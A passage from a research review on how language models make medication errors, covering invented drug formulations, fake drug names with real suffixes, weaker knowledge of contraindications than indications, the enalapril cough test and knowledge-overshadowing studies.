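One task was to list every formulation of a drug available in the United States, including its strength. GPT-4o gave a complete and correct list for 138 of 290 drugs (47.6%). On average, it left out 1.23 real formulations per drug and added 1.14 that do not exist. Its lists averaged 0.79 errors for drugs with fewer than five formulations and 6.08 for drugs with more than ten, partly because longer lists leave more room for error. GPT-4o missed 358 of 2,088 real formulations and so listed about 83% of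 them, which makes the study's reported overall accuracy of 65.6% seem too low.

In another task, GPT-4o wrote an order for each of 38 drugs, giving the dose, route and frequency. Two pharmacists found drug errors in six of the orders, and two of those errors look like confusion between formulations of the same drug. GPT-4o ordered 150 mg of bupropion twice a day without specifying the sustained-release tablet. The ordinary tablet does not come in that strength and requires three or four doses a day, while the sustained-release tablet fits the order. Similarly, the schedule in its diltiazem order suited the 12-hour version but not the ordinary one.

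These could be near-neighbour errors, in which GPT-4o attached one product's schedule to another. It could also have retrieved a correct order for the slow-release product but left out the letters that identify it. Both errors would produce the same written order.

In the remaining task, GPT-4o had to find the interacting pair, if there was one, in each of 83 lists of three to six medicines. It received each list five times and was right 54.7% of the time on average, but it named a medicine that was not on the list for only two of the 83 lists. Substituting another name therefore seems to be rare when the names are already in the prompt.

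GPT-4o also repeated many of its errors. It gave more than one answer for 33 lists and was completely correct for 33, so it must have given the same wrong answer all five times for at least 17. With a web search, average accuracy rose to 69.2%. But on the 24 lists with no interaction, the median score fell from 100% to 40%, because the model reported interactions that did not exist.

### Names that belong to no drug

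Some researchers have tested models with names that do not belong to any drug. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can recognise fabricated medications. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models mistook the names of Pokémon, the creatures in a Japanese game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists.

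This can happen without any resemblance to a particular drug. A list of medicines implies that everything on it is a medicine, and models often accept what a prompt implies. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes an experiment with 300 medical queries, each containing one made-up detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that in the same experiment, a one-line caution in the prompt sharply reduced these errors. A general caution would be less likely to help so much if the models had confused the fake terms with real ones.

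Models can also invent drug names. Several did so when answering obscure questions in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used China's licensing examination for pharmacists.

Mo and colleagues used the partly systematic naming of drugs to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the setting. Official naming schemes give related drugs a shared affix, often an ending, such as the "-cillin" in many penicillins. The researchers took real drugs such as ampicillin from an American Medical Association list and built two kinds of fake name. One kind joins a made-up beginning to a real ending, as in "dimicillin", and the other is entirely made up, as in "dimiglimto".

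Researchers gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, invented drug names, some of which had real drug endings. In one task, the model had to choose between the definition that the ending implied, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug". In the other, it had to say whether the drug was effective for a particular condition. Models were generally more likely to treat a name as a real drug if it had a real ending. Since the questions were otherwise the same, the ending must have caused the difference. The effect persisted even for names such as "tablecillin", which begin with an everyday word.

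The researchers then checked 70 answers in which a model had treated a fake drug as real. In 55 of them, at least some of the claims were true of a real drug. Often the model had treated the fake name as another name for that drug. People in pharmacies make a similar error when an unfamiliar name reminds them of a familiar one, except that the fake names don't belong to any drug.

### How much a model relies on the ending

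Tests with fake names show that an ending can affect a model's answer, but not how much the model relies on endings when the drug is real. Mo and colleagues measured that reliance by replacing the beginning of a real name (the stem), the ending, or both. The probabilities in the table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Name | Stem | Ending | Probability of the correct definition |
|---|---|---|---|
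| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| Dimicillin | Made up | Real | 0.70 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Made up | 0.20 |
| Dimiglimto | Made up | Made up | 0.10 |

The full name raises the probability by 0.80 compared with nonsense. The ending alone raises it by 0.60, so the affix score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The stem alone raises it by 0.10, for a stem score of 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the holistic score, the share of the increase that requires the complete name. In this example, the model's answer depends mostly on the ending.

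Mo and colleagues did this for 653 real drugs, with ten made-up variants of each. They assigned each drug to the source with the highest score, unless two were nearly tied or the real name had little reliable effect. The counts below are for Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Main source of the answer | Olmo 3, definition | Olmo 3, effectiveness | Qwen2.5, definition | Qwen2.5, effectiveness |
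|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| Little reliable effect | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

The ending mattered more when the model had to choose a definition than when it judged effectiveness. This makes sense because an ending identifies a drug's class but gives less information about the individual drug. The bottom row is large partly because many of the drugs are obscure. Of the 653 names, 122 occur fewer than 100 times in Olmo's training text, and 37 never occur.

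Relying on a drug name's ending is often harmless, since the ending usually indicates the right class. It becomes a problem when the model attributes a fact about one drug to another. Olmo 3 gave antazoline, an antihistamine, the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. It also credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with targets and trial results from other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Both drugs had high affix scores. Olmo 3 correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which had higher holistic scores. These four illustrative cases cannot establish how often reliance on an ending leads to an error.

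*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a related shortcut in Chinese, where models rely too much on a medicine's name to identify its ingredients.

Researchers who study pharmacy errors can ask people what they were thinking, but a model's explanation seems to be a poor guide to how it chose an answer. Mo and colleagues asked models to explain their choices for 70 real drugs where the models had relied heavily on the name's ending. Olmo 3 chose the right definition for 56 of the drugs and mentioned the ending in only three explanations. Qwen2.5 chose correctly for 51 and also mentioned the ending in three.

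Causal interventions gave more direct evidence. The researchers ran Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 on an entirely made-up name, then replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run on a name with a real ending. At roughly layers 2 to 10, the replacement had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name. In later layers, the strongest effect was at the last token of the prompt. This fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, except that some of the information added to the subject here comes from the drug's class rather than from what the model has learned about the drug itself.

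### Spelling, meaning or frequency

Edit distance is a natural measure of how similar two names look to people, who see letters, but a model receives tokens. A tokeniser might cut hydroxyzine into "hydro", "xy" and "zine", and hydralazine into "hyd", "ral" and "azine". The names would then share no tokens, even though eight of their 11 letters match. Two names that look quite different to a pharmacist could also begin with the same token. Visual similarity is therefore a poor guide to which names a model will confuse.

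Models can still learn about spelling indirectly, from text that discusses it or from many words that share the same parts. Mo and colleagues found no significant link between how a tokeniser split a name and how much the model relied on its ending, so the shortcut apparently doesn't depend on the ending being a separate token. This result is only about endings and doesn't show whether tokenisation affects confusion between whole names.

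The evidence is strongest for a combination of spelling and meaning as the cause. Models respond to a group of letters that indicates a class of drugs, then sometimes supply facts about another drug in that class. But even in the clearest example, which involves antazoline and naphazoline, spelling, class or co-occurrence could each have led Olmo 3 to the wrong mechanism. The two names have an edit distance of 3 and a letter-pair similarity of 0.63, which makes them about as alike as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. They also share an ending, and they often appear together in text because some eye drops contain both drugs.

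Frequency seems to affect how much a model relies on such cues, but the effect is modest. When Olmo 3 chose definitions, its affix scores were higher for drugs that were rarer in its training text, with a rank correlation of −0.21. For questions about effectiveness, the correlation was −0.06, which is not significant. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), by Olmo's developer Ai2, states more broadly that the model relied more on the affix for rarer drugs, but this held only for the definition task.

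No known study has used real pairs of drugs to separate the effect of similar names from the effect of similar uses. The ISMP list includes pairs suited to this. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine have similar names but different uses, while lamotrigine and levetiracetam have similar uses but names that look different. A researcher could ask a model about many pairs of each kind, matched for how common the names are, and count how often a wrong answer about one drug is true of the other. Unrelated pairs would show how often this happens by chance.

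No one seems to have tested whether Tall Man lettering helps a model, either. Capitals in the middle of a word usually change how a tokeniser splits it, so hydrOXYzine may reach the model as an unusual sequence of tokens. That could make the name more distinct, or it could weaken the link to what the model has learned about hydroxyzine. The 77 names that Lambert and colleagues tested already have error rates from both a laboratory and a pharmacy chain. Running the same names through a model would show whether it has trouble with the same ones as pharmacists.

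## What a drug treats and who must not take it

A model can identify the right drug and still get facts about it wrong. The most dangerous error is probably confusing the conditions a drug treats with the conditions that rule it out, such as by recommending ciprofloxacin for myasthenia gravis. The *LABEL* study by Rayeed and colleagues (November 2026) examined both kinds of fact. It helps explain why models do badly on questions about contraindications, but it does not test whether they mistake contraindications for indications.

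### Comparing each drug with itself

The study took its facts from PrimeKG, a public database that links drugs, diseases and genes. PrimeKG holds 9,388 indications and 30,675 contraindications, taken from DrugCentral, another database. The researchers wanted to know how often ordinary text contains each kind of fact. Famous drugs have longer Wikipedia articles and more research papers than obscure ones, so a simple count across all drugs could be misleading. They therefore chose 574 drugs and drew three indications and three contraindications at random for each.

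They searched text about each drug for the disease's name or a synonym, then combined the results with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. When every drug has three indications and three contraindications, this statistic is a ratio of two counts. Pairing each indication with each contraindication gives nine pairs per drug. One count is the number of pairs in which only the indication appears in the text, and the other is the number in which only the contraindication does. The table gives both counts for five invented drugs.

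| Drug | Indications found | Contraindications found | Pairs with only the indication found | Pairs with only the contraindication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (famous) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| E (obscure) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 4 |

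The odds ratio is 10 / 4, or 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that the text favours neither kind of fact. Drugs A and E add nothing to either total, although one is famous and the other obscure, so a drug's fame does not affect the ratio.

If drugs have different numbers of facts, the formula also divides each drug's counts by its number of facts, *n*:

odds ratio = Σ(*ad* / *n*) / Σ(*bc* / *n*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of indications found and not found, and *c* and *d* are the same for contraindications.

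### Ordinary text favours what a drug treats

Rayeed and colleagues searched Wikipedia articles, abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and FDA labels. Only 472 of the drugs had a label.

| Text | Indications found | Contraindications found | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
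| FDA label, whole text | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The choice of abstracts does not explain the gap. Half of the PubMed search was for papers about treatment and half was for papers about harm, yet the odds ratio was the same as in an earlier run that searched only for the drug's name. The contraindications are also not too obscure to appear in writing, since the labels include them about as often as they include the indications.

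A better objection is that drugs in PrimeKG have about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article can't list dozens of them. The researchers tested this with a regression that held the number of facts per drug fixed. Indications were still more likely to appear in Wikipedia or PubMed, but their odds were only about 1.4 times those of contraindications, compared with the headline figure of 2.19. Among drugs with 13 or more facts of the relevant kind, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the imbalance therefore seems to come from the length of the lists.

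The study also includes a control to check that the search method itself does not create gaps. Another database, Hetionet, separates drugs that treat a disease from drugs that only relieve its symptoms. Both relations are benefits, so Wikipedia should contain them about equally often, and overall it did (57.3% and 56.1%). But among the 51 drugs with both kinds of fact, the within-drug odds ratio was 2.48 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 5.08), as large as the main result. Rayeed and colleagues discount this ratio because it lost significance once they held the number of facts fixed. That may be fair with so few drugs, but the control result is more ambiguous than their summary of "no gap" suggests. The FDA labels are better evidence that the method does not create gaps, because the same search for the same facts found no imbalance there.

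### What the database counts as a contraindication

A sentence can name a drug and a disease without saying that patients with the disease must avoid the drug, so four annotators read 160 of the matching sentences. Where PrimeKG recorded a contraindication, 82% to 83% of the sentences warned that the drug might cause or worsen the disease or should be used with caution. Only 10% to 11% ruled the drug out. One typical sentence warned that ketorolac, a painkiller, belongs to a class of drugs that raises the risk of a heart attack. PrimeKG's "contraindications" are therefore much broader than the term suggests.

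The official texts for ciprofloxacin differ in how they word a single risk. The boxed warning covers myasthenia gravis, but the contraindications section does not, and neither does the same section of the FDA label for the extended-release tablets. Pfizer's *ciprofloxacin injection* puts myasthenia gravis under "Warnings and Precautions", where the label text on the drug directory NDClist states that this class of antibiotics "may exacerbate muscle weakness" in patients with the disease. The patient guide held by DrugCentral is stricter and states that people with a known history of the disease should not use the tablets.

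A database that records a single relation between a drug and a disease loses these differences, and so does an answer key built from it. PrimeKG lists the disease as a contraindication, but under the name "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". The label uses only the broader name, so the *LABEL* study counted the contraindication as missing from it, even though the disease is in the boxed warning.

Some entries in PrimeKG may be wrong. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, compared PrimeKG with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. For a typical indication, the odds that a patient received the drug were about three times as high if the patient had the disease. For contraindications, the odds were about 1.1 times as high, much the same as for drugs and diseases that PrimeKG does not link. If doctors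 were following PrimeKG's contraindications, the odds should have been lower for patients with the disease than for those without it.

Doctors consistently avoided the drug for 649 of the contraindications, but for 1,817 their prescribing consistently contradicted the database. Prescribing is an imperfect test, since doctors may knowingly accept a risk when a patient has no better option. But Du and colleagues also found clear errors. PrimeKG lists heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, as a contraindication for fondaparinux, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for it. If a model said that fondaparinux treats this condition, a test scored against PrimeKG would mistakenly count the answer as a wrong-relation error.

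### Larger models learned more about treatment

To test models, Rayeed and colleagues drew a new sample of 600 indications, 600 contraindications and 600 off-label uses (treatments outside a drug's official approval). Each contraindication prompt named a drug and continued "is a drug that must not be given to patients who have". The model's answer was whichever of five diseases it gave the highest probability, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy for five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

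| Qwen2.5 size | Indications | Off-label uses | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5B | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3B | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7B | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14B | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

Accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications but by only 5.0 on contraindications from the smallest model to the largest. These are small, older models, so the results do not show how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026.

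The researchers suggest that the models did badly on contraindications because their training text contained fewer of them. They can show only a correlation, since Qwen's developers have not released the training data. Missing text also can't be the whole explanation. Even when Wikipedia contained the fact, the 14B model was right about 84.2% of indications but only 40.0% of contraindications, although this group included just 40 contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues think prominence matters, because an article usually opens with a drug's uses and puts its warnings in long lists.

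The broad meaning of "contraindication" in PrimeKG may also lower the scores. A model could have learned that ketorolac raises the risk of a heart attack without ruling the drug out for everyone who has already had one. Because the prompt is about who "must not" take the drug, the model might reasonably choose another answer.

This test measures missing knowledge, not swapping. The researchers drew the four wrong options at random from diseases that PrimeKG lists under the same relation for other drugs. A wrong answer was therefore usually a disease with no recorded link to the drug. The drug's own indication could appear among the options only by chance, so the models could almost never choose it.

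### Similar diseases and the option to decline

A harder test had 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications. Most of the wrong options were now diseases close to the correct one in a medical classification. The models could also answer "Not enough information to tell". It also included two more open models from 2024, OLMo-2 and Granite-3.1.

| Model | Indications: correct | Contraindications: correct | Contraindications: wrong | Contraindications: declined |
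|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

Granite had the lowest accuracy on contraindications, but it was also the least likely to give a wrong answer, because it declined to answer two thirds of the questions. OLMo-2 was right more than twice as often as Granite and wrong more than three times as often. OLMo-2 could well be more dangerous for a patient, despite its higher accuracy.

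Many of the wrong answers were near-neighbour errors, but only because most of the wrong options were near neighbours. The test therefore can't show that models tend to pick similar diseases when they are wrong. Some of the errors are also debatable. In the question about ciprofloxacin, the correct answer was "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", and Qwen2.5-7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia". Both are forms of the disease in the drug's boxed warning, so the model had apparently learned the risk even though its answer was marked wrong.

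### Giving the model a source

Rayeed and colleagues then repeated the questions with a passage about the drug from Wikipedia and PubMed. When the passage contained the correct disease, the three larger models' average accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. They conclude that models use written facts about safety just as well as written facts about benefits.

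The gains are similar, but with these passages the three models answered about 88% of the indication questions correctly and only 46% of the contraindication questions. They also declined to answer 41.6% of the contraindication questions, even though the correct disease was in the passage, compared with 5.8% of the indication questions. These refusals don't necessarily mean the models read poorly, because "not enough information" is a defensible answer when a passage only warns of a risk and the question asks who must not take the drug.

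When the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its family, accuracy fell by 8.9 points on contraindications and 11.3 on indications, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. A patient would probably want a model to decline when the passage lacks the answer.

As a remedy, the study proposes routing questions about what a drug treats to Wikipedia and PubMed, and questions about who must avoid it to the FDA label. The table compares the two sources on the 346 contraindication questions for which a label was available.

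| Does the label contain the correct disease? | Questions | Correct with Wikipedia and PubMed | Correct with the label | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 135 | 40.0% | 55.8% | +15.8 |
| No | 211 | 17.1% | 12.2% | −4.9 |

Labels helped considerably when they contained the answer, but most did not contain it. Across all contraindication questions, the gain was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 6.6). Across both kinds of question, routing gained only 1.5 points (−0.2 to 3.2) over using Wikipedia and PubMed for everything.

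The test probably overstates how well routing works, for two reasons. The researchers selected the source themselves, whereas a real system would have to recognise what kind of question it had received. They also cut each passage around mentions of the correct disease or its family, which a real system could not do because it would not know the answer. However, the answer key counts a label as lacking a disease if the label uses a broader name, as with myasthenia gravis, so labels may be more useful in practice than these results suggest.

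A system that uses drug labels should search the whole text, because only 2.6% of PrimeKG's contraindications appeared in the labels' "Contraindications" sections, while 22.9% appeared in the full labels. It also needs to check which ingredient a warning is about. The study's search for tretinoin, a skin treatment, returned the label of a gel that also contains the antibiotic clindamycin, and the label warned about bowel disease because of the clindamycin.

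Rayeed and colleagues also recommend structured databases for answering safety questions. But when Du and colleagues gave a language model relations from the PrimeKG database, the model followed those that doctors' prescribing contradicted about as readily as those that prescribing supported. Using a database to answer safety questions would therefore pass the database's errors on to the patient.

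### Asking a model to name the relation

Another way to test for confusion between relations is to give a model a drug and a disease and ask how they are related. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges* while investigating why models recommend too many medicines. GPT-4, for example, recommended an average of more than 80 per patient, over three times as many as doctors had prescribed.

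Zhao and colleagues took linked pairs from PrimeKG and asked models from 2023 and 2024 to label each one "indication" or "contraindication". The middle column shows how often the models labelled true indications correctly, and the last shows how often they mistook contraindications for indications. Zhao and colleagues did not list LLaMA-3's accuracy, but it can be calculated from the model's answers.

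| Model | Accuracy | Indications labelled "indication" | Contraindications labelled "indication" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% | 97% | 40% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 71.5% | 79% | 36% |
| MedAlpaca 13B | 64.0% | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.0% | 100% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 56.0% | 100% | 88% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 54.5% | 27% | 18% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 53.0% | 88% | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%. LLaMA-3 called almost everything an indication rather than guessing evenly between the labels, and ChatGLM3 and Qwen had the same tendency. MedAlpaca and LLaMA-2 instead labelled most true indications as contraindications. The published prompts list "indication" first, so a preference for the first option could explain some of this pattern.

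Zhao and colleagues also tried a version with "unknown" as a third option. Qwen then labelled 32% of contraindications as indications, down from 74%, and answered "unknown" for 49%, so many of its earlier errors were probably forced guesses. LLaMA-3 never answered "unknown" and still labelled 91% of contraindications as indications.

With the extra option, GPT-4's accuracy on contraindications fell from 94% to 38%, and it answered "unknown" for 59% of them. When there are only two labels, a model can get a contraindication right by recognising that the drug does not treat the disease, so the 94% probably overstates what GPT-4 had learned about safety. When the third option was "off-label use" instead, GPT-4 gave that label to 31% of contraindications and called another 4% indications, so it presented 35% of the contraindications in PrimeKG as conditions to treat.

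These errors are closer to associative errors than those in the *LABEL* scaling test, where a wrong answer usually joined a drug to an unrelated disease. Here the drug and the disease are linked, but a model that answers "indication" gets the relation wrong. Defaulting to "indication" is also plausible given the *LABEL* study's text search, since ordinary text mentions indications more often.

But LLaMA-3 could equally default to "indication" regardless of the drug and disease. Zhao and colleagues did not test pairs of unrelated drugs and diseases. If LLaMA-3 would also call a random pair an indication, its errors do not depend on an association between the drug and the disease.

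Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) did include unrelated pairs in *MHGraphBench*. They asked 15 models to choose between "indication", "contraindication", "off-label use" and "none" for pairs of drugs and psychiatric conditions in PrimeKG. The best model, GPT-5.2-chat, agreed with the database 58.6% of the time. Across all the tasks in the benchmark, the models averaged 59.1% on items about indications and 35.8% on items about contraindications. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.9% and 30.3%. Such a gap could arise because a model defaults to "indication" or because it knows little about contraindications. Liu and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the models chose, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

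### The missing experiment

No known study has measured how often models choose a drug's indication when it is offered as a wrong answer to a question about that drug's contraindications. The table shows what such a question might look like for ciprofloxacin.

| Option for "Who should avoid ciprofloxacin?" | Purpose |
|---|---|
| People with myasthenia gravis | Correct answer |
| People with a urinary tract infection | The drug's own indication |
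| People with a peptic ulcer | A reason to avoid a different drug |
| People with migraine | A common condition with no link to the drug |
| Not enough information to tell | Lets the model decline |

A model might choose urinary tract infection only because it is a common disease. To control for this, a researcher could offer the same option in questions about drugs that do not treat it, such as metformin. If a model chose it in 30% of the questions about drugs that treat urinary tract infections and in 10% of the questions about other drugs, the 20-point difference would measure the effect of the association. The subtraction would remove the effect of how common the disease is, much as Rayeed and colleagues removed the effect of how famous each drug is.

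The reverse question would present myasthenia gravis as a condition that ciprofloxacin might treat. This could show whether swaps are more common in one direction. The direction matters because taking a dangerous drug is more likely to harm a patient than avoiding a useful one.

The 574 drugs in the *LABEL* study have three indications and three contraindications each, so most of the material exists. A pharmacist would first need to remove conditions that a drug can both treat and cause, such as diarrhoea with ciprofloxacin, and contraindications that are only warnings. The researcher should also ask about each contraindication separately, with unrelated diseases as the wrong options. If a model recognised myasthenia gravis in that separate question but chose urinary tract infection when that was an option, ignorance of the warning would probably not explain the error.

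## A familiar side effect against the order of events

A model can also follow a familiar link when the question rules it out. Enalapril is a blood pressure drug in the class called ACE inhibitors. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference, lists these drugs among the common causes of chronic cough. Peter Farag, a specialist in internal medicine, gave language models a case in which the cough began before the patient received enalapril, and most of them still attributed the cough to the drug.

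### The cough test

Farag shared his first results on LinkedIn. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) gives the fullest account, including the prompt and the results of two rounds of testing. The prompt gives the model the role of a lung specialist. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a regular check-up, she forgets to mention the cough, and her doctor happens to diagnose high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The model must determine the trigger of the cough and ask for clarification until it can do so confidently.

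The cough began before the enalapril, so the drug can't have triggered it. Farag's answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without causing heartburn. He expected the models to ask about heartburn, rule out the drug and then miss the reflux.

| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 8 | 13 |
| Always right | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Sometimes right | None | Grok 4.20 (beta) |
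| Wrong | All 8 | The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Number of runs | Not reported | 40 for Grok, not reported for the others |

In September, none of the models' responses included a clarifying question, and some advised stopping enalapril, which could leave the woman's blood pressure untreated. Some models still made the error even when Farag told them to write out a timeline. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" and then attributed the cough to enalapril.

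Grok 4.20 runs several copies of itself that debate the answer. According to Polevikov, it never gave the right answer in debates shorter than 25 seconds. It was right in 2.5% of those shorter than 33 seconds and in 97.5% of longer ones. These can't all be success rates from 40 runs, because a rate of 2.5% requires at least 40 short debates, which would leave no long ones. Longer debates probably produced more correct answers, but the size of the effect is unclear. Farag's explanation is that a long debate is more likely to include a copy that checks the timeline.

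Farag tested the models on only one case. Repeating a prompt measures how stable a model's answer is, not how often the model makes similar errors in other cases. The test also lacks a control. Farag could have replaced enalapril with losartan, a blood pressure drug that rarely causes a cough. If the models had also attributed the cough to losartan, the link between enalapril and coughing would not explain their error, and they might be attributing symptoms to whatever drug a case mentions.

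The intended answer, reflux, is also debatable, because the prompt does not contain enough information to establish it, and asthma can cause a cough too. Polevikov does not explain how Farag would have graded a model that blamed the asthma. The finding that the models wrongly blamed enalapril is therefore more reliable than any score for identifying the true cause.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 published clinical cases. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete information, but failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. As in the cough test, the models settled on one answer too early, but the study does not show that a familiar association was the reason.

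Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested tempting associations more directly, with 500 everyday questions. They started from words that people readily associate, then had a GPT model write choices in which the tempting option could not work. They explain the idea with a similar question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance makes walking tempting, but the car has to be there to be washed.

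Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The problem therefore extends well beyond the cough example, but because the questions were designed to mislead, these rates do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a model might neglect part of a question. Suppose a prompt contains two conditions, A and B. A overshadows B if the model gives almost the same answer as it would without B:

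p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

In the cough test, A would be a cough in a patient prescribed enalapril, and B would be the fact that the cough began before the prescription.

The same group proposed a formula for how often this happens in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025):

R(P) = α log(P / P<sub>c</sub>)

*P*, or relative popularity, is the number of training examples of the common pattern divided by the number of examples of the rare one. If the training data contained 1,000 passages in which a cough followed an ACE inhibitor and 10 in which the cough came first, *P* would be 100.

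*R*, the relative hallucination rate, is the rate at which the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, divided by the rate at which it gives the same answer when it is right. If a model blamed enalapril in 45% of cases where the cough came first and in 90% of cases where the drug came first, *R* would be 0.5. The constant α sets how steeply *R* rises, and *P*<sub>c</sub> is the popularity ratio at which the formula gives an *R* of zero. Researchers estimate both constants from data.

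The effect of doubling *P* follows directly:

R(2P) − R(P) = α log(2P / P<sub>c</sub>) − α log(P / P<sub>c</sub>) = α log 2

*P* cancels out, so every doubling adds the same amount to the error rate. Going from 10 to 20 has the same effect as going from 50 to 100.

The group's 2024 experiments provide a check on this. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) several existing models on artificial facts with a controlled imbalance between common and rare patterns. They also tried sequences of random tokens. The table gives the error rates for Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The last column is the total rise divided by 3.32, the number of doublings between 10 and 100.

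| Type of question | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% | 7.5 points |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% | 7.0 points |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% | 3.1 points |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 3.1 points |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 6.5 points |

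The formula fits the questions about place fairly well, with rises of 6.2, 8.4 and 6.6 points per doubling over the three intervals. It fits the questions about time less well, with rises of 3.6, 8.4 and 11.7 points. With random tokens, the rate reached its maximum of 100%, but the formula has no upper limit. The formula is therefore an approximation over a limited range, and its slope depends on the task.

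In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random-token sentences and fitted the formula to the models' errors. They then used it to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on artificial facts. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual error rate, or four percentage points if the actual rate were 50%. One task resembles the cough test because the model had to decide which of three events came first. The common examples described the order with "before" and the rare ones with "after".

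Since the researchers set the imbalance themselves, these experiments are good evidence that imbalance can cause a model to neglect part of a question. Applying the result to enalapril is harder because nobody seems to have estimated *P* for coughs that come before and after an ACE inhibitor in real training text.

The law has similar formulas for the length of the surrounding text and the size of the model. The evidence for length includes an example based on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box that may be alive or dead. When asked about a dead cat in the box, GPT-4o put the chance of the cat being alive at 0%. Given a longer description of the box's contents, GPT-4o answered 50%, although the cat was still dead.

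The evidence that larger models overshadow more is weaker. In the 2024 tests with random tokens at a 100:1 ratio, the smallest Pythia model had an error rate of 95.8% and the largest 92.7%. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. The models recalled references better on topics with more publications, and larger models did better among the 16 in the main analysis. The findings are compatible, because a larger model could recall more rare facts and still give a common answer when two compete. But they give no reason to expect larger models to make more factual errors overall.

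The 2025 study also describes a remedy for overshadowing, called CoDA. The method hides parts of the prompt in turn to find one that has too little influence on the model's answer. It then compares each answer's probability with and without that part, and favours answers that the part makes more likely. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Probability with the full prompt | Probability without the words that show the cough came first | Ratio |
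|---|---|---|---|
| Enalapril | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Reflux | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 |

The model would normally answer "enalapril", but CoDA would select "reflux" because it has the higher ratio. On the artificial questions about time, CoDA raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step instead lowered its accuracy slightly, from 41.4% to 40.4%.

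### Famous answers and strong links

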